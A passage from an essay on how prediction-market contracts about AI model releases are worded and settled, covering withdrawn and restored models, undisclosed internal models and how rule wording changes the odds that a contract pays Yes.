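Other Kalshi templates could produce different answers again. *NEWRELEASE*, a template for commercial products, excludes anything labelled "beta", "preview" or "early access", even if everyone can use it. Google has launched Gemini models to the public with a preview label, and those launches would not count. Polymarket's Mythos rules, by contrast, accepted an open beta. The Kalshi template also requires a US release unless the contract specifies otherwise, so a model withheld from the rest of the world could still count.

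### Withdrawn and restored models

Fable 5 was public for only three days before the US government's order led Anthropic to suspend it. The release still counted on Polymarket because the contract required public access by 9 June but did not require that access to last.

If traders had disputed two proposals in a row on 9 June, the token holders' vote would have ended between 13 and 15 June, when the model was offline. The rules would still have favoured Yes, but the model's absence could have swayed voters. Kalshi's rulebook lets it avoid this problem by closing a contract as soon as the event occurs.

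After the suspension, Polymarket opened contracts on when access would return, and "restored" was as hard to define as "released". The Fable 5 rules, preserved by Polymarket Explorer, required public access within the United States. The Mythos 5 rules, in Orrery's *Will Claude Mythos 5 be restored for US customers by July 17* (2026), required only that one US partner or client regain access. Both sets of rules allowed restrictions by nationality.

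| What Anthropic might have done | Fable 5 contract | Mythos 5 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Reopened Fable 5 to the US public only | Yes | No |
| Reopened Fable 5 to US citizens only | Yes | No |
| Returned Mythos 5 to one US company | No | Yes |

Under the five-outcome draft question, any of these would have counted as restricted access at the time of the check. But in each case, one contract could have paid Yes on "restored for US customers". In the second case, a French engineer living in Texas would have been a US customer without access. Anthropic reopened Fable 5 worldwide, so nobody had to rule on the nationality clause.

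The generous terms for Mythos 5 made sense because the model had never been public, so requiring public access would have meant requiring more than Anthropic had suspended. But a single partner is a very low threshold. If the government had approved one company and refused a hundred others, the contract would have resolved Yes, and a headline about it would have badly misled anyone who hadn't read the rules.

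The Mythos 5 contract also gives the wrong date, April 2026, for the model's release to Anthropic's partners. The April model was Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June. Polymarket could settle the contract despite the error because the rules named Mythos 5 and the suspension date was right. If Anthropic had given a partner access only to Mythos Preview, traders could have argued about which model the contract covered.

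The contract also had no start date. According to Orrery's 1 July snapshot, all $3,700 of its trading had taken place in the previous 24 hours. The government had approved the return of Mythos 5 to more than 100 US organisations on 26 June, so the condition had probably been met before the first trade. The contract resolved Yes, but it had little value as a forecast.

Polymarket's Fable 5 rules had the opposite problem with names. They described Fable 5 as "also known as" Claude Mythos and accepted any model with either name, so a public release of Mythos 5 would have counted as the return of Fable 5. Kalshi's rules that month treated the two names as different models.

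### Models that outsiders cannot see

Anyone can check a claim of general availability by signing up, or a claim of open weights by downloading the file. A closed model leaves no such evidence. If a company says nothing, whoever settles the question can't tell whether it has no unreleased model worth mentioning or is keeping one secret.

Contracts about what happens inside AI companies therefore depend on disclosure. Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* template, whose name suggests a pause in AI development, lists xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and The New York Times as its sources. If one of the companies secretly did something relevant and the newspaper didn't find out, Kalshi would have no basis for ruling Yes.

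This pushes such questions towards No. If false reports are rare,

P(resolves Yes) = P(a closed model exists) × P(someone discloses it in time, if so).

A forecaster who thinks there is a 60% chance that a company has a finished model it won't release, and a 30% chance that, if so, the public would learn of it before the deadline, should answer 18%. Someone who reads that 18% as the probability that the model exists will underestimate the forecaster's figure by a factor of more than three.

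A later deadline for evidence would help. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published charts that included an internal model dated August. A question about Anthropic's internal models in August could have used those charts if it accepted evidence until the end of the year, but not if it closed in September. The question writer therefore needs one date for the state of the world and another, perhaps a year later, for the evidence. However, this locks up traders' money for longer.

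Several kinds of disclosure could make the closed tier easier to settle. Anthropic's policy already requires it to publish an analysis of internal models that are significantly riskier than the public ones. But the company judges whether a model meets that standard, and the requirement would not cover a closed model that is only slightly riskier.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. As passed, the law exempts those summaries from public-records requests, so an exchange could not use them to settle a contract.

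An outside organisation that tests models before release could publish how many were still unreleased six months later, without naming them, to avoid revealing any company's plans. This count could help settle a question about the industry as a whole but not one about a particular company. It would also miss any model the testers never saw.

Developers could also use a cryptographic commitment. A developer would write a dated statement about its best internal model, compute a short code (a hash) from it, and publish only the code. When it later released the statement, anyone could recompute the code and confirm that the text hadn't changed. This would prove when the developer wrote the statement but not that it was true, so an auditor would still have to check the model.

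Without such disclosures, a question writer can ask whether a company will publicly acknowledge an internal model that outperforms its best released one. That question is easy to settle, but the answer depends partly on how open the company will be. If the company became more secretive, it would appear to have stopped withholding models.

### Forecasting the ruling

The chance that a contract pays Yes depends on what happens and on how the decider will classify it. A forecaster can list the possible events and estimate a ruling for each:

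P(pays Yes) = the sum over all events of P(event) × P(Yes ruling, if that event happens).

Market prices sometimes isolate part of this. In *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, Hari (2026) compared the prices of two Kalshi contracts on 2 September. A contract on OpenAI releasing Astra before October traded at 98 to 99 cents, and one on the release of a model called "GPT-6 or greater" traded at 87 to 89 cents. If Astra was the only model that could satisfy either contract, traders saw about an 89% chance that its name would qualify once OpenAI released it. OpenAI launched it as GPT-6 Astra the next day.

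Hari applies the same reasoning to Mythos, multiplying an 85% chance that Anthropic would release another model of that tier before January by a one-in-four chance that the public version would be called Mythos, to get about 21%. The one in four is a rough guess, but it matches Laplace's rule for a name that Anthropic had not used for either of its first two public models in the tier. Fable 5.2 was a third public model without the name, so the rule now gives one in five.

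Suppose two exchanges offer contracts on a Mythos release in the first quarter of 2027, one using Polymarket's June wording and the other Kalshi's original wording. The probabilities are illustrative.

| What Anthropic does by the deadline | Chance | Yes ruling, Polymarket wording | Yes ruling, Kalshi wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a public model called Mythos | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Releases a public Mythos-class model with another name | 60% | 95% | 3% |
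| Releases only a restricted Mythos model | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| None of these | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Chance that the contract pays Yes** | | **67%** | **12%** |

The forecaster's view of Anthropic is the same in both columns, and the 55-point difference comes entirely from the rulings in the second row. Before spending more time on Anthropic's plans, the forecaster should reread the rules on names and check how each exchange has ruled on similar cases. On Polymarket, they can also ask for clarification on Discord, though the answer might move the price before they can trade on it.

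The ruling probabilities shouldn't be 0% or 100% unless the event is impossible to misread. Kalshi's handling of Fable 5 suggests it reads names strictly, while Polymarket's handling of Fable 5 and Cardi B suggests a broader approach. But these are very few cases, and different people may decide the next one. The 3% and 95% in the table allow for an unexpected ruling.

On Metaculus, the forecaster should also ignore the chance of an annulment, since an annulled question doesn't affect scores. If the chances are 45% for Yes, 45% for No and 10% for an annulment, the best forecast is 45/(45 + 45), or 50%.

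Kalshi might instead settle both sides at the last traded price. Suppose that after an ambiguous launch, a trader sees a 20% chance of such a settlement at 60 cents, and a 90% chance of Yes if Kalshi does rule on the question. A Yes contract is then worth 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 60 = 84 cents on average, so the trader shouldn't pay 88 cents for it, though that would be a good price if a ruling were certain.
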